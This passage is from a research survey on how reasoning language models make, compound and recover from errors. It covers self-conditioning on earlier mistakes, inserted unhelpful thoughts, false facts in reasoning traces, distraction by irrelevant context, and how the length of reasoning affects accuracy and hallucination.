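In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) studied arithmetic and other repetitive tasks with one correct output. They argue that small errors in the attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token affects the next one, add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It closely matched the results of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on a variety of tasks, with some deviations. If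 they are right, accumulated noise can make a model fail at a long calculation even when it can do each step.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The assumption that errors are independent also fails, at least when models answer without reasoning. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs no stored facts or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as right if the model changed its previous total by the correct amount, even if that total was already wrong.

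With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to fall that low. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. The more errors they put in, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and that the most likely continuation of an error-filled history is another error.

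Three larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and an instruction-tuned Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were right, so the length of the history was no longer a problem. Their accuracy still fell as the share of injected errors among the earlier answers rose.

Turning on reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting models without reasoning training to write out a chain of thought did not remove it.

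Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may make a model aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in front of it. Or leaving earlier traces out of the chat history may protect the model, because it then thinks about each turn afresh. The traces that Sinha and colleagues inspected didn't refer back to earlier answers. Deleting older turns from the history also helped models without reasoning, which suggests that at least part of the protection comes from ignoring old answers. Deleting turns works for a running total, where only the latest total matters, but not for a task that depends on something from much earlier.

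Asking models to check their work was less successful. Gemma 3 models prompted to think step by step did better at first when told to verify the previous total, but the checks used up their context window and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 with reasoning on hardly improved and often failed at the verification itself, sometimes by making new arithmetic errors. Checking can raise $c$ in the correction formula, but it also adds steps that can go wrong.

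Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100. GPT-5 with reasoning reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If a model never corrected its mistakes, it could reach 80% accuracy over 2,176 steps only with an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps.

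V3 and R1 come from the same base model, so the accuracy of short answers doesn't determine how long a trace can remain accurate. Writing out intermediate totals turns one hard calculation into many easy ones, each with a much lower error rate. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the trace from that of the training, although prompting other models to write a chain of thought also let them do longer calculations. It also concerns addition, which can be split into easier steps, unlike recalling a single stored fact such as a birthday.

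### Recovering from a bad start

Errors in earlier answers are easier to ignore than errors in the trace the model is still writing. Before the first reasoning models, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then made a false claim to justify it. When asked separately, ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%. Many of the false claims therefore came from commitment to an earlier answer rather than a lack of knowledge.

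A reasoning model can revise its reasoning before it answers. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning trace and let the model continue. They tested five distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 2,064 questions from five datasets in mathematics, science and programming.

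The inserted text was unhelpful in one of four ways. It contained only empty rambling, solved an unrelated problem, solved a slightly altered version of the question (for example, evaluating a polynomial at 6 instead of 8), or attempted the right question but reached a wrong answer.

All four kinds of unhelpful text lowered accuracy, by up to 92% of its original level. The models could usually recognise such text when asked to judge it. The larger models were nearly perfect at spotting text about an unrelated problem, yet they often continued it when it appeared in their own trace. Incorrect solutions to the right question were harder to spot, and models were much worse at judging them than at solving the same questions from scratch.

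The larger models were better at solving problems from scratch, but no better at recovering from a short piece of irrelevant text. When Yang and colleagues inserted only the first 10% of an irrelevant trace, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Two other families of reasoning models, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, showed a similar pattern.

Yang and colleagues read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model after such an insertion. In 28, the model carried on in the style of the irrelevant text. In 29, it stopped at least once to reconsider, but only to check a detail of the wrong problem. A trace with many phrases like "wait, let me check" can therefore look careful without correcting the mistake that matters. Yao and colleagues found a similar failure in factual traces, flaw repetition, in which a model restates the same mistaken idea.

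Telling the model in advance to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" straight after the inserted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when the text was an incorrect solution or a full solution to an altered question, and by 2 to 13 points in the other cases. Accuracy for the first two kinds of text still reached at most about half its normal level. Zhang, Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found that inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule made a base model worse at AIME problems. In the recovery experiment, the cue always followed text that was known to be unhelpful, so there was good reason to change course.

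These results probably understate how often models recover in ordinary use. The full-length incorrect solutions could end with a final answer, so the model had to overturn a finished solution and not just an early mistake. Yang and colleagues also inserted text that the model hadn't generated, and a trace would rarely contain an entirely unrelated problem. They tested only open models available in 2025, and none of their five question sets tested closed-book recall, as SimpleQA does. The experiment does establish that the text in a trace can change the answer, because they changed nothing else.

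### False facts in factual traces

The best evidence on factual questions comes from Gekhman and colleagues' audit of Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces. They took 100 traces for each question, extracted and filtered the facts as in their priming experiment, and had the same model check each fact separately with web search. The filter prevented a wrong answer stated in the trace from counting as a false fact, which would have made the result circular. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false. They discarded traces with no facts or with facts the checker couldn't judge.

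On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces without a false fact led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with one. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could produce this gap even if false facts did no harm. A model that knows little about an obscure musician is likely to get both the related facts and the answer wrong. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question. They kept questions with at least 10 traces of each kind, and dropped those where both kinds were always right or always wrong. They plotted each question's accuracy in hallucinated traces against its accuracy in clean ones. If false facts made no difference, the points should lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

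A slope below 1 is weaker evidence than it appears, because random variation in the clean traces also flattens the line. Suppose false facts have no effect, the questions' true accuracies are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and every clean group has 10 traces. An ordinary regression would then give a slope of about 0.83. With 50 traces per group, the slope would be about 0.96. How much of the reported difference is real therefore depends on the size of the clean groups.

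Gekhman and colleagues' simulation of trace selection avoids this problem because it averages accuracy over questions instead of fitting a line. They calculated how accurate the model would be if it answered each question using only traces of a certain kind.

| Traces used | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only those that recall facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
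| Only those whose facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Selecting traces with correct facts gained 3.4 points on SimpleQA-Verified and 2.9 on EntityQuestions. Much of the gain came from choosing traces that recalled any facts, correct or not, which fits the evidence for factual priming. Requiring the facts to be correct added only 1.1 and 1.4 points.

The simulation also shows that clean traces did so well in the first comparison mostly because easy questions produced more of them. If difficulty had played no part, using only clean traces should have raised accuracy to about 41.4% and 71.1%, the overall accuracy of clean traces, but it reached only 31.3% and 59.8%. The simulation left out questions that lacked one of the three kinds of trace, but these were only 25 of 1,000 questions in one set and 39 of 1,000 in the other.

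Even the small remaining difference doesn't prove that the false facts caused wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues compared traces that the model happened to write, and poor recall in a sample could produce both a false fact and a wrong answer without one causing the other. Traces with more facts are also more likely to count as hallucinated. If each fact has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that a trace contains a false one is 10% with two facts and 64% with 20. A model may list more facts when it is unsure of an answer, and so more likely to be wrong.

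The labels are another source of doubt. The checker was told to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so it probably marked some true but obscure facts as incorrect. Gekhman and colleagues checked 20 labels by hand and found them all accurate, but with so small a sample, the error rate could still be as high as about 14%.

Using the selection method in practice would also require a search engine to check the facts, and a system with a search engine could usually look up the answer directly. Gekhman and colleagues suggest rewarding factually supported steps during training instead, which is similar to what Li and Ng did with FSPO.

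### Answers that don't depend on the written steps

About a quarter of the traces with a false fact on SimpleQA-Verified, and about a third on EntityQuestions, still ended in a correct answer. The false fact may have been irrelevant, or the model may have retrieved the answer internally without using it. The compounding formula leaves out both possibilities because it assumes every step is necessary.

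On SimpleQA-Verified, 58.6% of clean traces, in which the checker found no false facts, still led to a wrong answer. A false supporting fact can't have caused these errors unless the extraction or the checker missed it. For many questions, the model apparently recalled true facts about the topic but not the answer, which suggests that the answer was missing from its weights or that the model couldn't retrieve it.

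An answer may depend little on the content of the text before it, since repeating "Let me think." produced most of the single-attempt gain from reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which reasoning models left out steps needed for their answers, or wrote steps that didn't match how they reached those answers.

The first false statement in a trace may therefore not be the cause of a wrong answer, because the model might have given the same answer without it. A direct test would replace a true fact in the trace with a false one, let the model continue, and compare the answers over many samples. Yang and colleagues' insertions come close to this test for mathematics, science and programming. For factual recall, the audit measured only how often false facts and wrong answers occurred together.

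## Whether distraction comes from the base model or from long reasoning

The errors in the last section began in the model's own text, but distraction can also begin in the prompt, when a model uses information irrelevant to the question. Experiments have found that models without reasoning training make this mistake too, so at least part of the weakness predates that training. Experiments have also found cases where a model ignores the irrelevant information in a short answer but uses it after a long trace, and in those cases the long reasoning causes the mistake.

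### Distraction without reasoning training

Shi, Chen and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 grade-school word problems, in many variants (*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, 2023). In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts her two months, so she spends $48 on soap in a year. The model answered $96 when the problem included a sentence about a neighbour who buys shampoo every 10 months.

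The accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 fell from 95.0% on the original problems to 72.4% when an irrelevant sentence was added. It answered only 6% of the problems correctly with every added sentence. The accuracy of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, fell from 80.0% to 68.4%. Sentences on the same topic as the problem lowered accuracy the most. Code-davinci-002 scored 63.1% with these and 80.7% with sentences about something else.

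Neither model had reasoning training, so such training can't be the cause. But the prompts included a worked example, which led both models to write out their steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have been less distracted if they had answered briefly. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) comes closer to testing this, because it measures how added text changes the score a model gives to the correct next token before the model has written anything. Irrelevant or random text lowered that score slightly in every model except the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Related text could help. Asked to finish a sentence saying that people in Argentina speak the language of something, Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football", but it switched to Spanish after reading a sentence about the language of Russia.

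Newer models do much better on the 2023 problems. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 the hardest ones, in which the irrelevant sentence shares the problem's topic, characters and range of numbers. All three models remained highly accurate, and longer reasoning made almost no difference. The problems had been public for two years, so the models may have seen some in training. Models still show a weakness in more controlled tests. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated problems from graphs of linked quantities so that they could control exactly what irrelevant information each problem contained. The irrelevant information affected both the steps that models chose and their arithmetic.

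### Counting a cat and a dog

Gema and colleagues also found no decline in performance with longer reasoning on three ordinary arithmetic benchmarks (MultiArith, ASDiv and GSM8K), so they designed tasks on which longer reasoning might hurt performance. They tested nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and the Qwen team, all released in 2025.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of the traces in two ways. In the "controlled" setup, they told the model to use a full budget of, for example, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, and added a keyword such as "think harder" to the prompt. For a budget of zero, they switched off reasoning in the Claude models and gave the open models an empty reasoning block. They couldn't switch off reasoning in OpenAI's models, so they ran those at low, medium and high effort. In the "natural" setup, the prompt didn't mention a budget. They sampled five answers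 to each question and ranked them by length, then compared the accuracy of all the shortest answers with that of all the second shortest, and so on.

The simplest task is to count two things. In one prompt, the model is told that it has a cat and a dog, and that there is a 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams and the dog 148 grams. It is then asked how many animals it has. The answer is always 2. Each prompt contains one to five distractors, which are either mathematical statements, like the probability in this example, or snippets of Python code.

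| Distractor | How length varied | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | On request | Near 100%, falling to 85–90% | Stays near 100% | No clear trend |
| Mathematics | Naturally | Similar fall | Slight fall | From 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Code | On request | Near 100%, falling to about 80% | Rises with length | No clear trend |
| Code | Naturally | Smaller fall | Rises with one distractor, no clear trend with more | Roughly stable |

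In their traces, models typically started with the distractor, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the distractor. They seemed to be trying to use every piece of information in the prompt. This helps on most exam questions, where all the information matters.

The o3 results look better than they are. On the prompts with code, o3 improved as it reasoned for longer, but it still scored lower than Opus 4, even after Opus 4's score had declined. On the prompts with mathematics, o3 was stable, perhaps partly because it wrote shorter traces than the other two models.

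OpenAI's o3 also tended to treat an easy question as a famous hard one. One variant of the task describes a room of $n$ people with a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday. The question is how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models often started to solve the birthday paradox instead. Adding more distractors made o3 more accurate, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

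Distractors seem to lower accuracy mainly when they look like something to calculate with. When Gema and colleagues replaced mathematical distractors with remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment, accuracy fell by at most about 2 percentage points.

A second family of tasks had the models predict students' grades from real data on habits such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study hours had by far the strongest correlation with grades, at 0.73. With no reasoning, Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours, but as its traces grew longer it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Other models showed mixed results, and Qwen3-32B's predictions improved with trace length when the prompt asked for more reasoning. The remaining tasks were logic puzzles, discussed below, and safety questionnaires that don't test distraction.

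### Longer and more realistic distractors

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, used distractors that were less artificial than a cat's weight and closer to what a deployed model might encounter. They tested seven reasoning models on 11 datasets covering questions about documents, reasoning, safety-related behaviour and tool use. Each question appeared alone, after unrelated documents, after an unrelated chat history, or after a "hard negative", which is text that resembles the question but doesn't help to answer it. Most of these distractors were over 12,000 tokens long.

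Lee and colleagues report losses of "up to 80%". This figure is the relative fall in the harmonic mean of one model's scores, an average that a single very low score can lower sharply. Most of the drop comes from a retail customer-service task, where the model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, went from 10.2% to 0.8%. Simple averages of the same scores give smaller losses.

| Model | Average with no distractor | Average with hard negatives | Relative fall | Fall in the harmonic mean |
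|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 57.0 | 29% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 75.8 | 57.1 | 25% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 59.8 | 21% | 30% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 26.8 | 45% | 81% |

A loss of 15 to 23 points is still serious. The loss also varied widely between tasks, and on competition mathematics, hard negatives lowered gpt-oss-120b's score by only 3 points but DeepSeek-R1's by almost 35. Unrelated documents usually did less harm, lowering Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmonic mean by 9%. Most of the scores are pass@k rather than single-attempt accuracy, so a user who asks once could see a different loss.

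Among six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more robust, except that the two largest did about equally well. Lee and colleagues didn't test base models or purely instruction-tuned ones, so their results can't show how much of the weakness existed before reasoning training.

They found that the more closely a distractor resembled the question, the more tokens the models used and the less accurate they were. The distractor's length didn't have this effect, so longer input doesn't explain the extra tokens. On Gema and colleagues' counting task, Qwen3-4B also gave much more attention to the distractor when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

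Lee and colleagues then sampled five answers to each question and sorted them by length, as in the natural setup. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on a multi-step question set and on the retail task, but less accurate on a test of social bias and a set of logic problems. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark.

### What sorting by length can show

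Hard questions produce both longer traces and more mistakes, so a comparison across questions can wrongly blame length for the effects of difficulty. Comparing several answers to the same question avoids this error, but it doesn't show that length causes the mistakes. The model itself determines how long each trace runs, and a trace may be longer because the reasoning had already gone wrong.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a distractor confuses a model at the start of 20% of its attempts. Confused attempts are always longer than unconfused ones, and they are right 40% of the time, compared with 95% for unconfused attempts. In a set of five attempts, the longest is a confused one if the set contains any, which has probability $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. The longest attempts are then right 58% of the time and the shortest 95%. This 37-point gap could arise even if stopping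 the confused attempts early would not have corrected any of them.

The reversal that Lee and colleagues found with hard negatives has the same problem. A distractor can both lengthen a reasoning trace and lead to a wrong answer, so answers with the longest traces would become less accurate even if the extra reasoning did no harm.

Gema and colleagues' results on logic puzzles suggest that this worry applies in practice. Each of the 200 puzzles gives clues about several people or objects, and the model has to work out which properties belong to which. When the models chose their own reasoning length, all nine were less accurate in their longer traces. When the prompt asked for more reasoning, three Claude models and o3-mini became more accurate overall, and the other five showed no clear trend. DeepSeek-R1's fall from 70% to 30% accuracy on the counting task also disappeared when the prompt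 set the length.

Requested budgets are a better test of cause and effect, but they changed the actual length of the traces only modestly, and an instruction to use every token may itself push a model to look for complications. Gema and colleagues therefore ran a third setup in which the prompt told the models that they didn't need to use the whole budget. The Claude models still became less accurate on the counting task with mathematical distractors as their traces got longer, so their decline isn't just a result of being forced to keep going.

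### Wandering and randomness

A model's reasoning can also wander when the prompt contains no distractor. Researchers call one form of this "underthinking", in which a model keeps abandoning promising lines of thought before finishing them. Gema and colleagues saw something similar when they read the shortest and longest traces for the logic puzzles. In the short traces the model worked through the clues systematically, while in the long ones it often tried every possible arrangement and doubted deductions it had already made. Their reading was informal, and they didn't count how often a model abandoned a line that would have led to the right answer. Smaller puzzles also contained some distracting clues, so the wandering wasn't always spontaneous.

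If long traces wander, repeated attempts at the same question should end in different places. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this with Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually taking at least 30 samples per question. They split each model's error into a consistent part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{total variance}}{\text{total error}}$$

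A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0, and one whose errors are entirely random has an incoherence of 1. A more accurate model can have a higher incoherence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and we measure error by squared distance from the right answer. A model that is right half the time has an incoherence of 0.5. One that is right 90% of the time has an incoherence of 0.9, because it makes fewer mistakes but a larger share of its error is random.

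Incoherence rose with the length of the trace on science questions and with the number of actions in programming tasks. Part of the increase reflects difficulty, since harder questions produce longer traces. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at their median length. The longer answers were substantially more incoherent than the shorter ones, but about as accurate.

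Longer traces on these tasks were more erratic, but their similar accuracy means they were not worse overall. The pattern changed again when the experimenters set the length. Larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model but Sonnet 4. This fits the idea that an unusually long trace is often a sign that the model is having difficulty, while a larger budget gives it room to correct itself.

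Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate, but on science questions their incoherence was nearly identical to that of smaller models for traces of the same length. On general-knowledge questions, larger models were more consistent when the questions were easy, but equally or slightly more erratic on the hardest ones. A stronger base model may therefore reduce the number of errors without making the remaining ones more predictable.

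### Losing the instruction

Drift can also mean that a model stops following an instruction as its trace grows. The evidence for this is mixed. Gema and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on several tasks in which the instruction conflicts with a strong habit. In one, the model must repeat an ungrammatical sentence without correcting it, and all three models did better with longer reasoning. In another, the model must write a new ending to a well-known phrase. Here o4-mini and o3 again improved with longer reasoning. Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning on than with it off, but it got no worse as its traces grew.

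Accuracy did not keep falling as the traces grew, which suggests that long traces were not pushing instructions out of view. But these instructions were short and were the whole task, so they were hard to lose. An instruction about the language or format of the reply would be a tougher test, because the model could solve the problem correctly without following it. In the tool experiments by Yin and colleagues, reasoning training itself only slightly lowered the model's ability to follow instructions.

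Models sometimes lose track of an instruction for reasons unrelated to their reasoning trace. When Lee and colleagues put an unrelated chat history after the question rather than before it, models tended to answer the last message in the chat. This caused the largest drop in performance of any placement they tried.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

The most informative comparison uses the same model and the same distractor, with reasoning on and off. It also needs both modes without the distractor, since reasoning changes accuracy anyway. The extra distraction caused by reasoning is then

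$$(a_{\text{on}} - d_{\text{on}}) - (a_{\text{off}} - d_{\text{off}})$$

where $a$ is accuracy on the question alone and $d$ is accuracy with the distractor. If a model scores 90% on plain questions and 80% on distracting ones with reasoning on, and 70% and 50% with it off, the result is −10 points. Reasoning has made that model less distractible.

Gema and colleagues' counting task comes closest to this test. They didn't report accuracy without distractors, but counting a cat and a dog is so easy that we can safely assume it would be near 100% in both modes. With reasoning off, the distractors barely lowered Opus 4's accuracy. With long reasoning, mathematical distractors lowered it by 10 to 15 points and code distractors by about 20. The weights are the same in both modes, so the long trace caused these larger drops.

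The result doesn't extend to every model. For two reasoning models from the Qwen team, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, accuracy on the mathematical distractors rose between no reasoning and a short trace, then levelled off. With code as the distractor, longer reasoning made Qwen3-32B less accurate and left QwQ-32B about the same. The effect of reasoning on distractibility therefore depends on the model and the distractor, and probably on how developers trained the model.

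In the same tool experiments, with an irrelevant tool as the distractor, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B both often invented or misused a tool even with reasoning off. Turning reasoning on made this much more common in Qwen3-8B but only slightly more common in Qwen3-32B.

*Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) compares answers with reasoning on and off for questions without added context. In both models tested, one from the Qwen family and one from Tencent's Hunyuan family, reasoning corrected some wrong answers and made a smaller number of right answers wrong. An error that appears only with reasoning on may therefore not be due to the distractor, so the comparison needs these plain questions too.

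Irrelevant text can also make a trace shorter. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tests a newer hybrid model, Qwen3.5-27B, on mathematics problems with a long input added. With reasoning on, its average trace shrank by 53%, from 8,003 tokens to 3,762. With reasoning off, its responses shrank by 19%, from 1,664 tokens to 1,348. Lee and colleagues likewise found that outputs were slightly shorter with longer distractors, but longer with distractors that resembled the question. Output length is therefore more sensitive to surrounding text when reasoning is on, but a shorter trace isn't necessarily less accurate.

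Work on models that take images compares reasoning models with the models they were trained from, which tests the effect of the training as well as of the reasoning trace. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), the original Qwen2.5-VL model mentioned the distractor (the irrelevant part of the image) in 19.0% of its answers, and most of its reasoning versions mentioned it more often. Across all the models, wrong answers mentioned the distractor much more often than right ones. Some of the increase in reasoning models may be harmless, because they tend to write longer answers, which have more room to mention everything. But among wrong answers alone, the reasoning models also mentioned distractors more often than the original models did, which suggests that some of them treated the distractor as evidence.

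These comparisons suggest that models are sensitive to irrelevant text before any reasoning training, and that long reasoning makes some models more sensitive, sometimes substantially. None of them measures both effects in the same model family by testing the base model, the reasoning model with its trace switched off, and the reasoning model with its trace switched on.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore irrelevant information. In the 2023 experiments by Shi and colleagues, this raised code-davinci-002's accuracy on the distracting problems from 72.4% to 77.8%. Including an irrelevant sentence in the worked example instead raised it to 76.8%, and doing both raised it to 78.1%. Taking a majority vote among 20 answers raised accuracy more, to 88.1%.

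Voting over several answers helps when the errors are random. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. If a distractor misleads a model in the same way every time, more attempts don't help. Even with voting, code-davinci-002 could solve only 30% of the problems no matter which of the irrelevant sentences was added, up from 6% without voting.

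Examples in the prompt can also help a model rely on more predictive information. When Gema and colleagues included 8 or 16 students with their real grades, Opus 4 went back to relying on study hours, and more reasoning no longer hurt its predictions. The same was true of the other models except o3-mini. This requires solved examples of the same task, which users often don't have.

Lee and colleagues compared a prompt designed for long documents with three kinds of training, all using a new dataset of questions with distractors. The most elaborate method gave the model one reward for a right answer and another for quoting or paraphrasing the useful part of the prompt in its trace. The table gives the harmonic means with hard negatives.

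| | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Special prompt | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Fine-tuning on worked answers | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer reward only | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, both rewards | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

Reinforcement learning on prompts with distractors helped the two smaller models considerably. Most of that gain came from rewarding right answers, and the extra reward for finding the useful text added only about 2 points in each model. The largest model gained 2.8 points in total. The paper reports that model's score with hard negatives before training as 41.6 in one place and 35.0 in another, so differences in the test setup could easily explain a gain that small.

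The gains from the answer reward suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make models more distractible. Yang, Huang and colleagues also found that training on problems with strong distractors made models more accurate, including on problems unlike those in the training set. Training mostly on mathematics problems in which nearly every number matters does little to teach a model that some information is useless.

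## How long reasoning compares with short answers in the same model

Even in a single model, some reasoning can be better than none without more reasoning being better still. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini questions from SimpleQA, it got 82.4% of them wrong at its minimal reasoning setting, 40.6% at low effort, and more than 55% at high effort. A comparison of only two settings could therefore suggest either that reasoning prevents hallucinations or that it causes them, depending on which two were chosen.

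### Ways of varying the length

Many models have an effort setting, usually low, medium or high. It is simple to use, but it may change more than the length of the reasoning. High effort could also make a model more likely to commit to an answer, and an outside experimenter can't separate that effect from the effect of longer reasoning.

A token budget sets a rough limit on how long the model reasons. If the budget is too small, the model may stop reasoning before it reaches an answer. Zhao and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the amount of a defendant's bond in 2006. With a budget of 256 tokens, it planned how to recall the figure, stopped there and answered "I don't know". With 512 tokens, it finished reasoning and gave a confident wrong answer, so the smaller budget avoided the error only because it left the reasoning incomplete.

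For open models that have neither control, researchers use budget forcing, introduced in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). When the model tries to end its trace, a program blocks the end marker and adds "Wait" so that the model continues. The program can also end a trace early. Budget forcing raised their model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most of the apparent benefit of length in such experiments to the low scores of traces that the program cut short. Adding "Wait" sometimes raised accuracy, sometimes lowered it and sometimes left it unchanged. The word also hints that something is wrong, so its effect doesn't come only from the added length.

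Sorting several samples by length keeps the model fixed, but a long trace may be a symptom of an earlier problem, as the last section explained.

Difficulty is the most serious confound, because models write longer traces for harder questions. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, divided competition mathematics problems into thirds by how often each model solved them. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 5,300 tokens on the easiest third and 15,700 on the hardest. Within each third, its correct answers were shorter than its wrong ones, but its correct answers to the hardest problems (14,400 tokens) were longer than its wrong answers to the easiest (13,700). *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that five reasoning models also tended to write longer traces for puzzles that took people longer,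 with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30.

Turning off a model's reasoning doesn't always make its answers short, which complicates comparisons with reasoning on. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested six models with their thinking mode disabled. They mostly gave bare answers to yes-or-no questions, but often wrote out their reasoning in the reply when a question was open-ended. This makes the benefit of reasoning look smaller than it is.

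### Some reasoning against none

Zhao and colleagues tested six models with no or almost no reasoning, and again with a modest amount. The table gives their SimpleQA results as percentages, with the result for reasoning off before the arrow and the result for reasoning on after it. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | No answer | Error rate among attempts |
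|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 | 55 → 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 | 85 → 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 | 70 → 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 | 62 → 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 | 95 → 90 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 | 92 → 91 |

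GPT-5 improved the most with reasoning, giving twice as many right answers and fewer wrong ones while using only 477 reasoning tokens per question. This fits the evidence that reasoning recovers stored facts. Qwen3-8B cut its wrong answers by more than half but got no more questions right, so nearly all of its improvement came from declining to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined half as many questions with reasoning and was about as unreliable as before on those it attempted, so both its right and wrong answers increased. Claude Sonnet 4's small changes are hard to interpret because its prompt with reasoning on also included an instruction to use all of its thinking tokens.

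Reasoning helped more on FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts. All six models answered more questions correctly, with gains from 2.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 50.3 for GPT-5. GPT-5 had declined 75% of these questions at minimal effort, so some of its gain came from attempting questions it could already answer.

Extended thinking can help newer models on some kinds of questions and hurt them on others. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 on questions about situations described in the prompt. On questions about what the prompt said, extended thinking lowered the hallucination rate from 2.8% to 1.1% for Sonnet and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Opus. On questions that required predicting what would happen next, it raised the rate from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus. The paper hypothesizes that a longer trace gives the model more chances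 to invent plausible intermediate events. This would explain why reasoning helped when the model only had to reread the prompt carefully.

Reasoning can also change how often a model commits to an answer, and the direction depends on the task. The Qwen3 models declined more SimpleQA questions with reasoning on. But when *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on detecting hallucinations in other text, they gave fewer "uncertain" verdicts with reasoning on.

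### More reasoning on closed-book questions

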